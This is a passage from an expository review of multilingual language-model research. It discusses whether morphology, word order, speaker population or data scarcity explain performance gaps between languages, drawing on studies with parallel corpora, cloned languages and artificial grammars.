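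Neither a simple shortage of text nor a tokeniser can explain the gaps, because the models learned from equal content and worked with single characters. Cotterell and colleagues point out two remaining explanations. The endings may add information, which would make the extra error irreducible. In Polish, for example, the verb in "I was" reveals the speaker's gender, which the English verb does not. Or the model may fail to learn endings that are predictable in principle, as when a subject and its verb both mark the plural, which would be a weakness of the model. The experiment with dictionary forms can't separate these explanations, because removing the endings also removes any information they carry.

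### Estimating content and difficulty together

The same group tried to reproduce the result a year later. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, covered 69 languages by adding Bible translations in 62 languages to the parliamentary speeches. Test collections of this kind often lack some translations, which can distort a simple average. In this invented example, language B has no translation of the short sentence:

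| | Short sentence | Long sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 50 bits | 100 bits | 75 bits |
| Language B | Missing | 110 bits | 110 bits |

The averages make B look 47% harder, but on the sentence that both languages have, B needs only 10% more bits. Mielke and colleagues avoid this error by estimating the content of each sentence and the difficulty of each language at the same time:

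y_ij = n_i · exp(d_j) · exp(ε_ij)

Here y_ij is the number of bits sentence i takes in language j, n_i is the sentence's amount of content, d_j is the language's difficulty, and ε_ij is random variation. In the example, n is 50 for the short sentence and 100 for the long one, and exp(d) is 1 for A and 1.1 for B. In a fuller version of the model, the random variation is smaller for sentences with more content, because a translator's individual choices tend to average out over a long sentence.

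This equation accounts only for gaps in the test data. To keep the training data equal, the researchers still needed text that existed in every language, so they selected 25,996 verses shared by 106 Bibles.

Mielke and colleagues found no significant correlation between a language's number of inflectional categories and its difficulty. The correlation was 0.091 for models that predict pieces of words and 0.110 for models that predict characters. The study covered 69 languages, but this test used only the 21 parliamentary ones because counts of inflectional categories were not available for many of the Bible languages. These were essentially the same languages as before, but the models and the method of estimating difficulty were new. Finnish became much easier with the new models, and they suspect that outliers such as Finnish had produced the earlier correlation. But with 21 languages, a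 correlation of 0.09 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.35 to 0.50, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

The best predictor of difficulty in the Bible data was the number of different words in the training text, but only for the models that predict pieces of words, not for those that predict characters. Mielke and colleagues suggest that the Bible may be too short for a model to learn all the pieces in a language with a large vocabulary. If so, models need more text in these languages to perform equally well, and the gap could shrink with a larger collection. Languages with more inflection also tend to have more different words (the correlation was about 0.69 in the parliamentary data), so the researchers concede that the original claim about inflection may be true.

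Mielke and colleagues also found a case in which unequal amounts of training data made some sentences seem intrinsically harder. With training text that was mostly translated, sentences originally spoken in a language seemed about 2.7% harder to predict than sentences translated into it. When they trained models on equal amounts of both kinds, the difference practically disappeared.

### Matching tokens and matching content

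Arnett and Bergen (2024) returned to the question with many more languages in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, comparing agglutinative languages with fusional ones. Agglutinative languages tend to use a separate piece of a word for each grammatical feature. The Turkish word "arabaları", for example, consists of "araba" (car), "lar" (plural) and "ı" (object of the verb). Fusional languages tend to combine several features in one piece, as in Spanish "hablo" (I speak), where the "-o" marks person, number and tense.

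The first analysis used 1,989 of the single-language models from *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*. Models for agglutinative languages did significantly worse than models for fusional languages trained on the same number of tokens, even after adjustment for language family.

Arnett and Bergen then tested three explanations. The first was that tokenisers cut agglutinative words in the wrong places. Across 22 languages, tokenisers found the boundary between a stem and its ending more often in agglutinative languages (66.3%) than in fusional ones (53.3%), the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The second was that tokenisers use their vocabulary less efficiently in agglutinative languages. One measure of efficiency explained about 3% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10% for language type.

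The third explanation was that the same number of tokens or bytes carries less content in agglutinative languages. To test it, they used models from *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024), whose training data had been scaled by byte premium. *Goldfish* includes 1,154 models for 350 languages, each trained on text equivalent to 5 MB, 10 MB, 100 MB or 1 GB of English. All 350 languages have a 5 MB model, but many have too little text for the larger sizes, so only 166 have a 100 MB model and 83 have a 1 GB model. Each model has its own tokeniser with 50,000 tokens and was trained on its text for ten passes.

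Among the Goldfish models, average perplexity was 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones, and the difference was not significant. Arnett and Bergen conclude that neither kind of language is harder for a language model to learn, and that the earlier gap came from differences in the amount of data.

Chang and colleagues also trained very simple models on the text used for the Goldfish models. These simple models, which predict each token mainly from the one before it, predicted text better than BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, in 20 of the 46 languages compared. Intrinsic difficulty can't explain why BLOOM did so badly in those 20 languages, because a far simpler model did better. BLOOM may have had too little training text in them, or too little capacity for so many languages at once.

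This evidence covers text prediction. The Goldfish models also did well on a grammar test, averaging 78.8%, but they scored only 28.2% on reading comprehension, where guessing would give 25%. Their scores therefore can't show whether languages differ on harder tasks, such as the Telugu puzzles, when models have equal amounts of data.

### A non-significant gap of 11 points

The Goldfish result is weaker evidence of equality than it may appear. Arnett and Bergen report a t statistic of 1.180 with 137.36 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.077, but in the usual two-sided test a t of 1.18 gives a p-value of about 0.24. A t of 1.78 would give 0.077, so one digit may be a misprint.

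The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −1 to 23 points with a t of 1.78, and about −7 to 29 points with a t of 1.18. Both intervals include zero and a gap twice as large as the one observed.

In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) raise the related objection that a significant gap in one set of models and a non-significant gap in another do not establish that the gap shrank. They also found four languages, three of them agglutinative, with perplexities above 300, when most were between 110 and 140. If all four had been exactly 300, leaving them out would reduce the gap from 11 points to about 8. It would also reduce the random variation, so the smaller gap could be either more or less significant than the original.

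The two sets of models differ in much more than how the researchers matched the data:

| | Models matched by tokens | Goldfish models |
|---|---|---|
| Languages in the comparison | Up to 252 | 154 |
| Parameters | 4.6 to 29.5 million | 39 or 125 million |
| Tokeniser vocabulary | Up to 32,000 | 50,000 |
| Text used to build the tokeniser | 10,000 lines | Up to 100 MB, scaled by byte premium |
| Text used for scoring | Separate text in each language | Translations of the same sentences |

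Any of these changes could have affected the gap. For instance, the tokenisers in the second set were trained on much more text. Poelman and colleagues also counted 149 usable languages in the Goldfish comparison, not the reported 154, and found that only three languages appear in the tests of all three explanations.

Arnett and Bergen's own figures also cast doubt on whether matching content closed the gap. The first set of models was already trained on equal numbers of tokens, and agglutinative languages needed only 3.5% more tokens on average to express the same content. Matching content would therefore give those languages only about 3.5% more text. Even if quadrupling the data halved the removable error, 3.5% more data would reduce that error by less than 2%. The difference may be larger for some languages, but so little extra text seems unlikely to remove a substantial gap.

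The 3.5% could be due to chance. Poelman and colleagues found that the analysis had counted each tokeniser's measurement three times, which inflates the t statistic by a factor of about √3. Correcting for this lowers the reported t from 2.507 to about 1.45, which is not significant.

### Objections to the measures

Poelman and colleagues also criticise the test of where tokenisers cut words. It checked only whether a cut fell between the stem and its ending, so a tokeniser that cut "gathered" into eight single letters would get a perfect score. It also ignored the boundaries between endings, although agglutinative words usually have several. When Poelman and colleagues checked every boundary in 13 languages, neither kind of language consistently did better. Badly placed cuts may therefore still contribute to the gap.

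Poelman and colleagues raise a more basic objection to comparing scores across languages at all. The Spanish sentence "Sabe jugar al ajedrez" can be translated into English as "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess". In their hypothetical example, the Spanish model has a perplexity of 20, and the English model has a perplexity of 22 on the first translation and 18 on the second, so the choice of translation decides which language looks harder. They say the same objection applies to bits per English character, because the models are still predicting different texts.

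The results of Mielke and colleagues indicate how large this problem is. Estimated difficulty had a standard deviation of only about 1% across four English translations of the same material, but about 5% across 11 German Bibles. Random differences in wording could therefore change which of two similar languages appears harder, but they should largely cancel out in an average over dozens of languages. Systematic differences would not cancel out. For example, if a language's grammar requires speakers to state something that English leaves unsaid, every faithful translation into it will contain extra information.

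The objection to perplexity per token applies fully to the first set of models, which had different tokenisers and test texts, but less to the Goldfish models. For those, Chang and colleagues calculated the total loss on the second half of each translated sentence, given the first half, so the result doesn't depend on the number of tokens. If the Goldfish figures that Arnett and Bergen call perplexities are these totals, the 11-point gap means agglutinative languages took about 8% more bits for the same content.

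Grouping languages into two kinds also hides large differences within each kind. Poelman and colleagues measured how many different tokens appear next to a given token inside words. The more different neighbors a token has, the harder it should be to predict the next token.

| Language | Kind | Average number of different neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | Fusional | 2.12 |
| German | Fusional | 4.04 |
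| Lithuanian | Fusional | 6.26 |
| Estonian | Agglutinative | 6.27 |
| Finnish | Agglutinative | 7.14 |

On this measure, Lithuanian scores almost the same as Estonian and very differently from English, although Lithuanian and English are both fusional. The measure follows the traditional grouping fairly well and could replace it with a continuous scale. Poelman and colleagues propose that the measure explains why agglutinative languages have higher perplexity, but they did not train models to test this. The measure also depends on the tokeniser, so a high value could be partly due to the tokeniser's design.

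### A better experiment

Poelman and colleagues list six things that researchers have to control when they relate word structure to performance:

- **Languages:** every hypothesis should use the same set.
- **Groups:** the languages in a group should be similar enough to justify an average.
- **Tokeniser:** the method of cutting up words and its settings affect every later step.
- **Vocabulary size:** a vocabulary that is too large for the training data leaves many tokens poorly learned.
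- **Text:** the training data should be comparable across languages, and ideally parallel.
- **Score:** the measure has to mean the same thing in every language.

To test the effect of byte premiums, they suggest training two models for each language with the same tokeniser, design and test. One would get a fixed amount of text, such as 10 MB, and the other would get that amount multiplied by the language's byte premium. Burmese, for example, would have one model with 10 MB and another with 51 MB. Researchers could then calculate

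change in the gap = (gap with equal bytes) − (gap with equal content)

and test whether this change is greater than zero. A lower perplexity for Burmese would not be enough, because any language with a high byte premium gets more text in the second condition and should improve. The gap between agglutinative and fusional languages has to shrink.

This experiment would isolate the effect of scaling the data, but the interpretation would still depend on why the byte premiums differ. A Georgian letter takes several bytes because of how UTF-8 works, and scaling corrects for that encoding difference. But longer words also raise the byte premium, and they can result from the morphology (the structure of words) under study. Scaling then gives a language extra text partly because of its morphology. Poelman and colleagues argue that byte premiums could have acted as an adjustment for morphology in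 Arnett and Bergen's result. If a model needs more tokens to learn the same content in one language, that language is harder per token even if it is no harder per unit of content.

The experiment is feasible, but perfectly controlled training data is scarce. Parallel collections in many languages are usually small. The Bible is one of the largest, but its vocabulary and style are unlike most modern text. Larger collections mix news, books and social media in different proportions for each language. Chang and colleagues think perfect comparability is probably impossible, since even direct translations are not fully equivalent.

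### How later work reads the evidence

The dispute remains open. Shani and colleagues treat Arnett and Bergen's result as evidence that most of the effect of word structure disappears once researchers control for tokenisation, encoding and the amount of data. They describe word structure as an interaction effect, so the same feature can harm performance with one tokeniser or amount of data and barely harm it with another. They also cite Park and colleagues (2021), who found that tokenisers that follow the internal structure of words considerably reduced the differences between languages.

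The tokeniser evidence is more direct than the Goldfish comparison, because it comes from changing how a model receives the words of the same language. Shani and colleagues also cite Mielke and colleagues as showing that tokenisation, dataset size and encoding account for the apparent effects of word structure. That reading is harder to accept, because the models in that study trained on the same content in every language, and Mielke and colleagues themselves thought that the original claim about inflection might still hold.

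*Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the effect of word structure on learning is hard to isolate. According to the paper, encoding efficiency seems to drive the gap between agglutinative and fusional languages, but many features of languages are matters of degree.

### Are languages with more speakers harder to learn?

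Other researchers have found differences between languages that remain after adjusting for many other factors. In *A large quantitative analysis of written language*, Koplenig, Wolfer and Meyer (2023) trained a simple language model on more than 6,500 documents in 2,069 languages. They found that languages that were harder to predict in one collection of texts also tended to be harder to predict in others, and they interpret this as evidence against the idea that all languages are equally complex.

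Being hard to predict is different from being slow to learn. Koplenig and Wolfer (2023), in *Languages with more speakers tend to be harder to (machine-)learn*, measured the two separately. For each document, they fitted a learning curve in which h is the final number of bits per symbol and b is how quickly the model approaches that level, so a lower b means slower learning. h is related to the limiting gap, and b to the equal-data gap at small amounts of text.

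Koplenig and Wolfer analysed 3,853 documents in 1,293 languages with three kinds of model. b tended to be lower for languages with more speakers, whether the models predicted words or characters, although earlier research had led them to expect that these languages would be easier to learn. They adjusted for language family, location, script and many other factors. The association kept the same direction in every version of the analysis and was significant in nearly all of them.

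Many of the documents were short, and they covered different subjects. In a second study, Koplenig and Wolfer therefore used 5,000 verses of the New Testament in 504 languages and 15,000 verses of the Old Testament in 138. They divided the verses into ten parts, used one part for testing, and trained models on one to nine of the others. They counted a language as harder if the model's loss fell more steeply as they added parts. They reasoned that a model for an easy language would learn most of what it needed from the first few. This study also supported the conclusion that languages with more speakers are harder to learn.

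The steepness of the curve is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A model that learned nothing from additional text would have a flat curve, and the method would count its language as easy. The models in the second study also predicted bytes, so scripts that need several bytes per character could slow learning. Many small languages use the Latin script, which may make them look easier. The first study doesn't share these weaknesses, since it estimated the final level separately, used models that predicted words and characters, and adjusted for script. The two studies are therefore more convincing together than either is alone.

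idw's *How languages make compromises* (2025) reports later research from the same institute, in which languages that were harder for models to process needed fewer symbols to express the same message. The smaller number of symbols may offset the greater difficulty of each one. For example, if one language needs 50 characters at 2 bits each and another needs 80 characters at 1.25 bits each, the first is harder per character, but both need 100 bits for the whole message. Shani and colleagues likewise argue that differences in predictability largely reflect choices such as word length. This could explain how languages that differ in difficulty per symbol can be equally difficult per message, but it doesn't directly explain differences in how quickly models learn.

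Languages with more speakers usually have more text, and models usually do better in them. If Koplenig and Wolfer are right that these languages also tend to be intrinsically harder for models to learn, models do better in them despite that difficulty, which makes scarcity a more important cause of many real gaps. Suppose a model's error is 10 points higher in a small language than in a large one, but would be 3 points lower if both had the large language's amount of text. Scarcity then accounts for 13 points, more than the observed gap.

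This reasoning depends on which languages a researcher compares. English has more speakers than Telugu, so the pattern would suggest that Telugu is easier and that its shortage of text matters even more than the gap implies. Danish has far fewer speakers than Telugu but more text on the web, so scarcity and difficulty would both put Telugu at a disadvantage against it. The pattern is also only an average over more than a thousand languages, so it can't show how hard Telugu is.

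## Training on identical languages in unequal amounts

Comparisons of real languages remain disputed partly because no two languages differ only in how much text they have. Researchers can avoid this problem by cloning a language, which means copying it exactly into a separate set of symbols. Neither version can be harder to learn than the other, and the researchers decide how much training text to use from each.

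### How to clone a language

A language model handles tokens as numbers. Suppose a tokeniser has 16,000 tokens and "river" is number 812. To create an identical second language, the researcher doubles the vocabulary and adds 16,000 to every token number in a passage, so that "river" becomes 16,812. The two languages share no tokens, and nothing in the untrained model links 812 to 16,812. The model can learn the link only from the similar contexts in which the two tokens appear.

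The method was first used to study how skills learned in one language transfer to another. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) made "Fake-English" by shifting the Unicode number of every character in English Wikipedia. They trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on English and Fake-English, then used only Fake-English examples to train it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right 78.0% of the time in Fake-English and 77.5% in English, so the skill transferred even though the two languages shared no pieces of words.

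In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) instead shifted the token numbers after tokenisation. Shifting the characters could make BERT's tokeniser split the two versions of "dry-cleaning" differently, because it treats some punctuation specially. They scored how well small models matched words and sentences across the copies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.70 when both copies contained the same Bible text and 0.25 when each contained a different half, although each copy then also had only half as much text.

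### A gap that only data can explain

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, used clones to vary the amount of text in each language. They trained GPT-2-style models with 85 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. They randomly assigned each passage to one of the two clones. For comparison, they trained separate models on a single clone.

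| Model | Tokens in copy 1 | Tokens in copy 2 | Perplexity, copy 1 | Perplexity, copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.2 billion | – | 21.9 | – |
| Separate | 600 million | – | 25.3 | – |
| Separate | 120 million | – | 48.4 | – |
| Shared, 50/50 | 600 million | 600 million | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Shared, 90/10 | 1.08 billion | 120 million | 22.5 | 32.8 |

With the 90/10 split, the rare copy's perplexity is 10.3 points higher than the common copy's. If the rare copy also had 1.08 billion tokens, the two would be interchangeable and have the same expected error, so the difference in data explains all 10.3 points.

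The gap would have been larger if the copies had not shared a model. A separate model trained on the rare copy's 120 million tokens reaches a perplexity of 48.4, and one trained on the common copy's tokens would reach about 22.5, a gap of almost 26 points. Training the shared model on the common copy's text removed about 60% of that gap, or about half if the gap is measured in loss per token.

### Token efficiency

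Schäfer and colleagues converted this benefit into an equivalent amount of text, as in the earlier experiments with 252 languages. Dividing that amount by the number of tokens the shared model actually had in the language gives its token efficiency:

token efficiency = (tokens a separate model would need) / (tokens of that language in the shared model's training)

A token efficiency above 1 means that the other language helped, and one below 1 means that it did harm. A separate model would need about 250 million tokens to match the rare copy's perplexity of 32.8. The rare copy had 120 million, so its token efficiency is 250/120, or about 2.08. The 1.08 billion tokens in the common copy therefore helped as much as about 130 million extra tokens in the rare one would have, which corresponds to a transfer weight of 0.12 in a scaling law like that of *ATLAS*. A model that treated the copies entirely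 as one language would have a transfer weight of 1 and a token efficiency of 10.

With the 50/50 split, token efficiency was only 0.89. Both copies scored 26.1, slightly worse than the 25.3 scored by a separate model trained on the same 600 million tokens. The model trained on both copies had twice as much English, but seems to have learned it as two unrelated languages that competed for its capacity.

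### Why a dominant language can help a rare one

The rare copy still did worse at 90/10 than either copy did at 50/50. The imbalance made each of its tokens more useful, but not enough to make up for having a fifth as many. With ten copies, however, the rare copies did better when the amounts were unequal than when they were equal.

| Ten copies | Tokens in each rarer copy | Perplexity | Token efficiency |
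|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 120 million | 35.7 | 1.67 |
| Half the text in one main copy | 67 million | 33.4 | 3.56 |

The rarer copies lost 44% of their text, and the model's predictions in them improved. The improvement is probably not due to chance, since two copies with equal shares differed by only 0.2 points (35.5 and 35.7).

Schäfer and colleagues propose that a dominant language leads the model to reuse the same internal computations for the others. They compared the gradients that the same passage produced in each copy. A score of 1 means that the two versions would change the model's parameters in the same direction, and 0 means that the changes are unrelated. The average was 0.53 with the 90/10 split and 0.07 with the 50/50 split, so under the 90/10 split, learning from one copy also tended to improve predictions in the other. The comparison doesn't establish why imbalance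 has this effect. The model may learn the main copy first, after which connecting the rare copy to what it has already learned is easier than learning the rare copy from nothing.

The benefit grew with longer training. With 2.4 billion tokens, the rare copy's token efficiency rose above 3, while the 50/50 model's fell to 0.73. With 4.8 billion tokens, the 90/10 split gave better results than the 50/50 split in both copies, so the rare copy did better with 480 million tokens than with 2.4 billion in a balanced mixture. A model with 303 million parameters also did better in both copies at 90/10. The benefit was also larger in a model with 11 million parameters than in the standard one, so it does not simply increase with size.

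These results complicate experiments that change a group's share of a fixed training set. In the longest runs, raising the rare copy's share from 10% to 50% increased its error. The copy is a clone, so it cannot be intrinsically harder than the other language. A researcher who saw the same result in a real language, however, might conclude that the language was intrinsically hard and that a shortage of text was not the problem.

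### Equal amounts at different times

Schäfer and colleagues also gave both copies 600 million tokens but changed the order. The first copy made up 90% of the text in the first half of training and 10% in the second half. Its final perplexity was 26.5, and the second copy's was 24.4. The order of training therefore produced a gap of 2.1 points between two identical languages with equal amounts of text. A researcher who defined difficulty as the gap at equal token counts would have concluded that the first copy was harder.

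When training switched completely from one copy to the other halfway through, the model forgot the first copy almost entirely. Its perplexity on the second copy was 31.4, worse than the 25.3 of a separate model, perhaps because training makes smaller adjustments in its later stages. Changing the mixture gradually worked better. With 3.6 billion tokens, it gave perplexities of 21.5 and 19.3, compared with 22.2 for both copies when the mixture stayed at 50/50 throughout.

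### Separate symbols as an obstacle

*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) examines why models share so little between balanced copies. Howe and Wingate trained models of up to about a billion parameters on as many as eight equal copies of English. One model with eight copies needed 5.0 times as many training steps to reach a given loss as a model with a single copy. By then, each of the eight copies had supplied 5/8 as much text as the single copy, which gives a token efficiency of 8/5, or 1.6. This agrees closely with the ten-copy result of Schäfer and colleagues.

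The disadvantage disappeared when Howe and Wingate gave each token the same starting numbers as its counterparts in the other copies. The models could therefore share what they learned across copies, but ordinary training did not lead them to do so. When given translation examples, the models quickly learned to translate between copies almost perfectly, but for most numbers of copies their predictions of ordinary text hardly improved. Nearly all of these results come from single training runs on passages of 64 tokens, so small differences between them mean little.

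Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested factual knowledge in larger models. They added documents about 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and controlled how often each fact appeared in each language. They then fitted

accuracy in language A = α + β_A·N_A + β_B·N_B

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of documents stating the fact in languages A and B. The ratio β_B/β_A is the value of a document in language B relative to one in language A. For two equal copies of English, it was −2.6% in a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% in one with 7 billion. Both figures are effectively zero, so a fact learned in one copy was of no use in the other.

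The copies had the same grammar and equal amounts of text, which leaves their separate symbols as the cause. When Gaber and colleagues forced matching tokens to share half of their internal numbers, the value of a document in the other copy rose to 82.7%. They also tested real languages by replacing each Arabic word with the tokens of an English translation, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the value from 0.9% to 12.6% for English and Arabic, and the same change raised it from 1.9% to 23.3% for English and Russian. With a shuffled Arabic dictionary, the value was only 3.0%, so the shared tokens must have the same meaning.

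Separate tokens also block the transfer of grammar. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English in two stages. Only the first stage had sentences like "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", which can teach a model that a verb agrees with its subject, not the nearest noun. These sentences raised final accuracy on agreement by 5.5 points when both stages used the same tokens, but the models failed to transfer the rule when the stages used separate tokens.

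K and colleagues found near-complete transfer, which seems to conflict with these results. But they used a different kind of model, BERT, which has some links between languages built in. Its training replaces some words with random tokens from either language, and both languages usually share special tokens and the numbers that mark word positions. When Dufter and Schütze removed all three links, their score fell from 0.70 to 0.12. The tasks also differ, since judging whether one sentence follows from another doesn't require recalling a fact. The newer studies of facts and training speed used equal amounts of each copy, so they don't test whether a dominant copy would help at 7 billion parameters.

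### English and French

Schäfer and colleagues repeated their experiments with English and French books. Because the two languages have different tokenisers and books, the table shows each perplexity divided by that of a separate model trained on 1.2 billion tokens of the same language.

| Rare language, with 120 million tokens | Perplexity | Relative to a separate model with 1.2 billion tokens |
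|---|---|---|
| English, separate model | 48.4 | 2.21 |
| English, alongside its clone | 32.8 | 1.50 |
| French, separate model | 34.1 | 2.13 |
| French, alongside English, no shared tokens | 31.9 | 1.99 |
| French, alongside English, shared tokens | 29.0 | 1.81 |

When English and French are trained in separate models, having a tenth of the text hurts them about equally. But in a shared model where English dominates, the English text helps French much less than it helps a clone of English. Sharing the tokens that appear in both vocabularies recovers some of the lost benefit.

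The results for English and French also give little support to the explanation for the clones' results. Gradients and internal representations were not clearly more alike in the two languages when one dominated. With longer training, the rare language's token efficiency fell below 1, whereas the rare clone's had risen. Larger models did increase the benefit, however. No training order beat a constant 50/50 mixture in both languages. Schäfer and colleagues therefore consider the evidence on the role of imbalance in real languages inconclusive, and they tested only one pair of related languages.

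Other studies of real languages don't settle the matter. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) found that the language of a text accounted for more of the variation in a model's internal representations when the training mixture was imbalanced, the reverse of the pattern in the clones. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) raised the share of English within a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens. Loss in the other languages stayed fairly stable until English made up about 40% of the text. English may have compensated for the reduced text in the other languages, but loss would also have stayed stable if their learning curves were already nearly flat.

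### From clones to real gaps

Schäfer and colleagues treat sharing between clones as a rough upper limit on sharing between real languages. A model that can't connect two languages that differ only in their symbols is unlikely to connect two that also differ in grammar and vocabulary. Even a model that can connect the clones may fail with real languages.

Schäfer and colleagues point out that the limit applies only when the real languages share no tokens. Real languages often share names, numerals and related words, which gives them an advantage that clones lack. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Gaber and colleagues, a document in the other language was worth 5.9% as much as a native one when the languages were English and Arabic, and less when they were two copies of English. The limit also depends on the mixture, since clones share much more at 90/10 than at 50/50.

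The languages in the 90/10 experiment differ only in how much training data they have, so it shows that scarcity alone can produce a large gap. It can't identify the cause of a particular gap between real languages, because they differ in other ways too. If Telugu had a perplexity 10 points higher than English on a fair measure, scarcity could account for all 10 points, or it could account for 4 and the tokeniser for the other 6.

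Researchers could get closer to an answer by training a model on the full English collection and an English clone with only as much text as Telugu has. If Telugu did much worse than the clone, the effect of scarcity on English would not fully explain the gap. The excess would not measure intrinsic difficulty, because Telugu, like French, gets less help from English than a clone does, and its learning curve may have a different shape. Separating these possibilities requires artificial languages that differ in grammar as well as symbols.

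## Training on different grammars in equal amounts

Cloned languages share one grammar, and researchers vary how much text a model gets in each. Researchers can also do the reverse and train models on equal amounts of text in languages with different grammars. Any gap in error is then an equal-data gap. They create these languages by generating sentences from an artificial grammar or by rewriting real text, so they know which rules differ.

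### How to generate a language

A probabilistic context-free grammar is a list of rules for building sentences, each with a probability. One rule might expand a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and another might add an adjective to a noun phrase 20% of the time. A program applies the rules until only words are left, which produces a tree. The probability of the tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules:

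P(tree) = Π P(rule)

In *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, White and Cotterell (2021) added switches to such a grammar. Each switch reverses the order of the parts in one kind of rule, such as whether a verb comes before or after its object. Reversing the parts doesn't change the probability of the rule, so they could generate a set of trees once and write out every tree in every order. They used invented words, such as "fusbenders" and "povify", but the table shows one of their sentences with English words instead. SUBJ and OBJ stand for particles that mark the subject and object.

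| Word order | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Similar to English | cats that chase me OBJ SUBJ said that dogs SUBJ barked |
| Similar to Japanese | me OBJ chase that cats SUBJ dogs SUBJ barked that said |

Each tree keeps its probability when the words move, so the best possible predictor would do about equally well in every order. Irreducible error therefore can't explain much of a gap between these grammars, though it might between real languages if one language's verb endings carry extra information. The match is only approximate because two trees can give the same phrase in one order but different phrases in another. In "small cat on the mat", the grammar can add "small" before or after "on the mat", and both trees give the same phrase. If both modifiers followed the noun, the two trees would give different word orders, and a predictor would have slightly more to predict.

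White and Cotterell used six switches to create 64 languages. For each language, they trained transformers, the design behind most current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads words in order and carries forward a limited memory of them. The LSTMs had similar perplexities in all 64 languages, while the transformers' perplexities varied considerably. The transformers did about as well with object–verb–subject order, which hardly any human language uses, as with subject–object–verb order, which is the most common. Both designs trained on the same sentences, so the difficulty of a word order depends on the model's design.

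### Gaps that appear only in longer sentences

In *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025) used a more flexible kind of grammar to create 96 languages. They trained models on sentences of three to eight words and tested them on sentences of up to 20. The table shows the average perplexity of LSTMs for four orders of subject (S), verb (V) and object (O).

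| Order | Sentences of 3–8 words | Sentences of 11–20 words |
|---|---|---|
| SOV | 38.7 | 131.9 |
| SVO | 38.7 | 160.7 |
| VSO | 39.1 | 180.9 |
| OVS | 38.4 | 205.5 |

The word orders differ by less than a point of perplexity on short sentences, but SOV has a far lower perplexity than OVS on long ones. The Telugu gap likewise appeared only in longer puzzles. Equal scores on one test after training on equal amounts of data therefore don't mean that a model has learned two languages equally well.

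On long sentences, LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks tended to have lower perplexity on word orders that are more common among human languages (correlations of −0.33 and −0.43). Transformers showed a significant correlation only on short sentences (−0.28). El-Naggar and colleagues suggest that the recurrent networks' limited memory makes them more like people.

Some of the gap on long sentences could come from the test. El-Naggar and colleagues sampled sentence patterns separately for each language, so, unlike in White and Cotterell's experiment, the long sentences in one language are not reorderings of those in another.

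### The same model design on artificial and real languages

*Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins, 2026) compares word orders in artificial and real languages. The artificial languages combine the six possible orders of subject, verb and object with five two-way switches, giving 6 × 2⁵ = 192 languages. The switches control the positions of relative clauses, adjectives, prepositions, clauses that go with verbs like "say", and words like "that" which introduce those clauses. A left-branching setting puts the dependent part first, as Japanese does, and a right-branching setting puts it last.

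They trained small transformers, with about 20 million parameters, on ten separately generated datasets for each language. All the languages had the same vocabulary, and fitting a tokeniser to any of them produced the same tokeniser. This removed differences in how words are split into tokens, which complicate most comparisons of real languages.

The models did better in left-branching languages. For all six base orders, perplexity generally rose as more switches were right-branching. The position of relative clauses had the largest effect. With 5 MB of text, putting them before the noun lowered perplexity by 4 to 7 points, although real languages put them after the noun about four times as often.

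The ranking of the base word orders depended on the amount of text. With 5 MB, SOV had the lowest average perplexity and VSO the highest. With 10 MB, the three orders that put the verb before the subject, including VSO, had the lowest averages, and SVO had the highest. The effect of branching also changed during training. In languages with the subject before the verb, right-branching versions were easier at first, by up to 28 points, but left-branching versions were easier by the hundredth training step.

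For real languages, Arzt and colleagues used the Goldfish models, which are similar in design and were trained on text with matched content. They compared the same 68 languages at four amounts of text. The table gives the median bits per English character, where lower is better.

| Dominant order | Languages | 5 MB | 10 MB | 100 MB | 1,000 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVO | 32 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.32 |
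| SOV | 22 | 2.13 | 2.02 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| VSO | 3 | 2.20 | 2.06 | 1.64 | 1.42 |
| None | 11 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

With 5 MB of text, SVO languages and SOV languages (which include Telugu) did equally well. With 1,000 MB, SOV languages needed about 10% more bits, and the SVO language did better in about 88% of pairs made up of one language from each group.

### Do word-order biases come from the data?

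Arzt and colleagues conclude that the biases we see in practice come from the data rather than the model's design, because the same design did best with different word orders in the two settings. They suspect data quality especially matters. Of the 19 SVO and SOV languages with the most resources, 14 are SVO, and well-resourced languages tend to have cleaner text.

The results count against the idea that transformers handle SVO better whatever the content, because SVO came last among the artificial languages at 10 MB. Results for BLOOM, a multilingual model, also show that word order alone doesn't determine performance. In its largest tested version, SVO languages needed more bits than SOV languages (2.81 against 1.82), although the difference was not significant. Most of BLOOM's SVO languages are African languages for which it had very little text.

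But the artificial languages also differ from real ones in having no meaning. Their grammar picks a verb and its object more or less independently, while in real text "drank" makes "tea" much more likely. This could matter for word order. In principle, an ideal predictor would need the same number of bits for a subject, verb and object in either order, because

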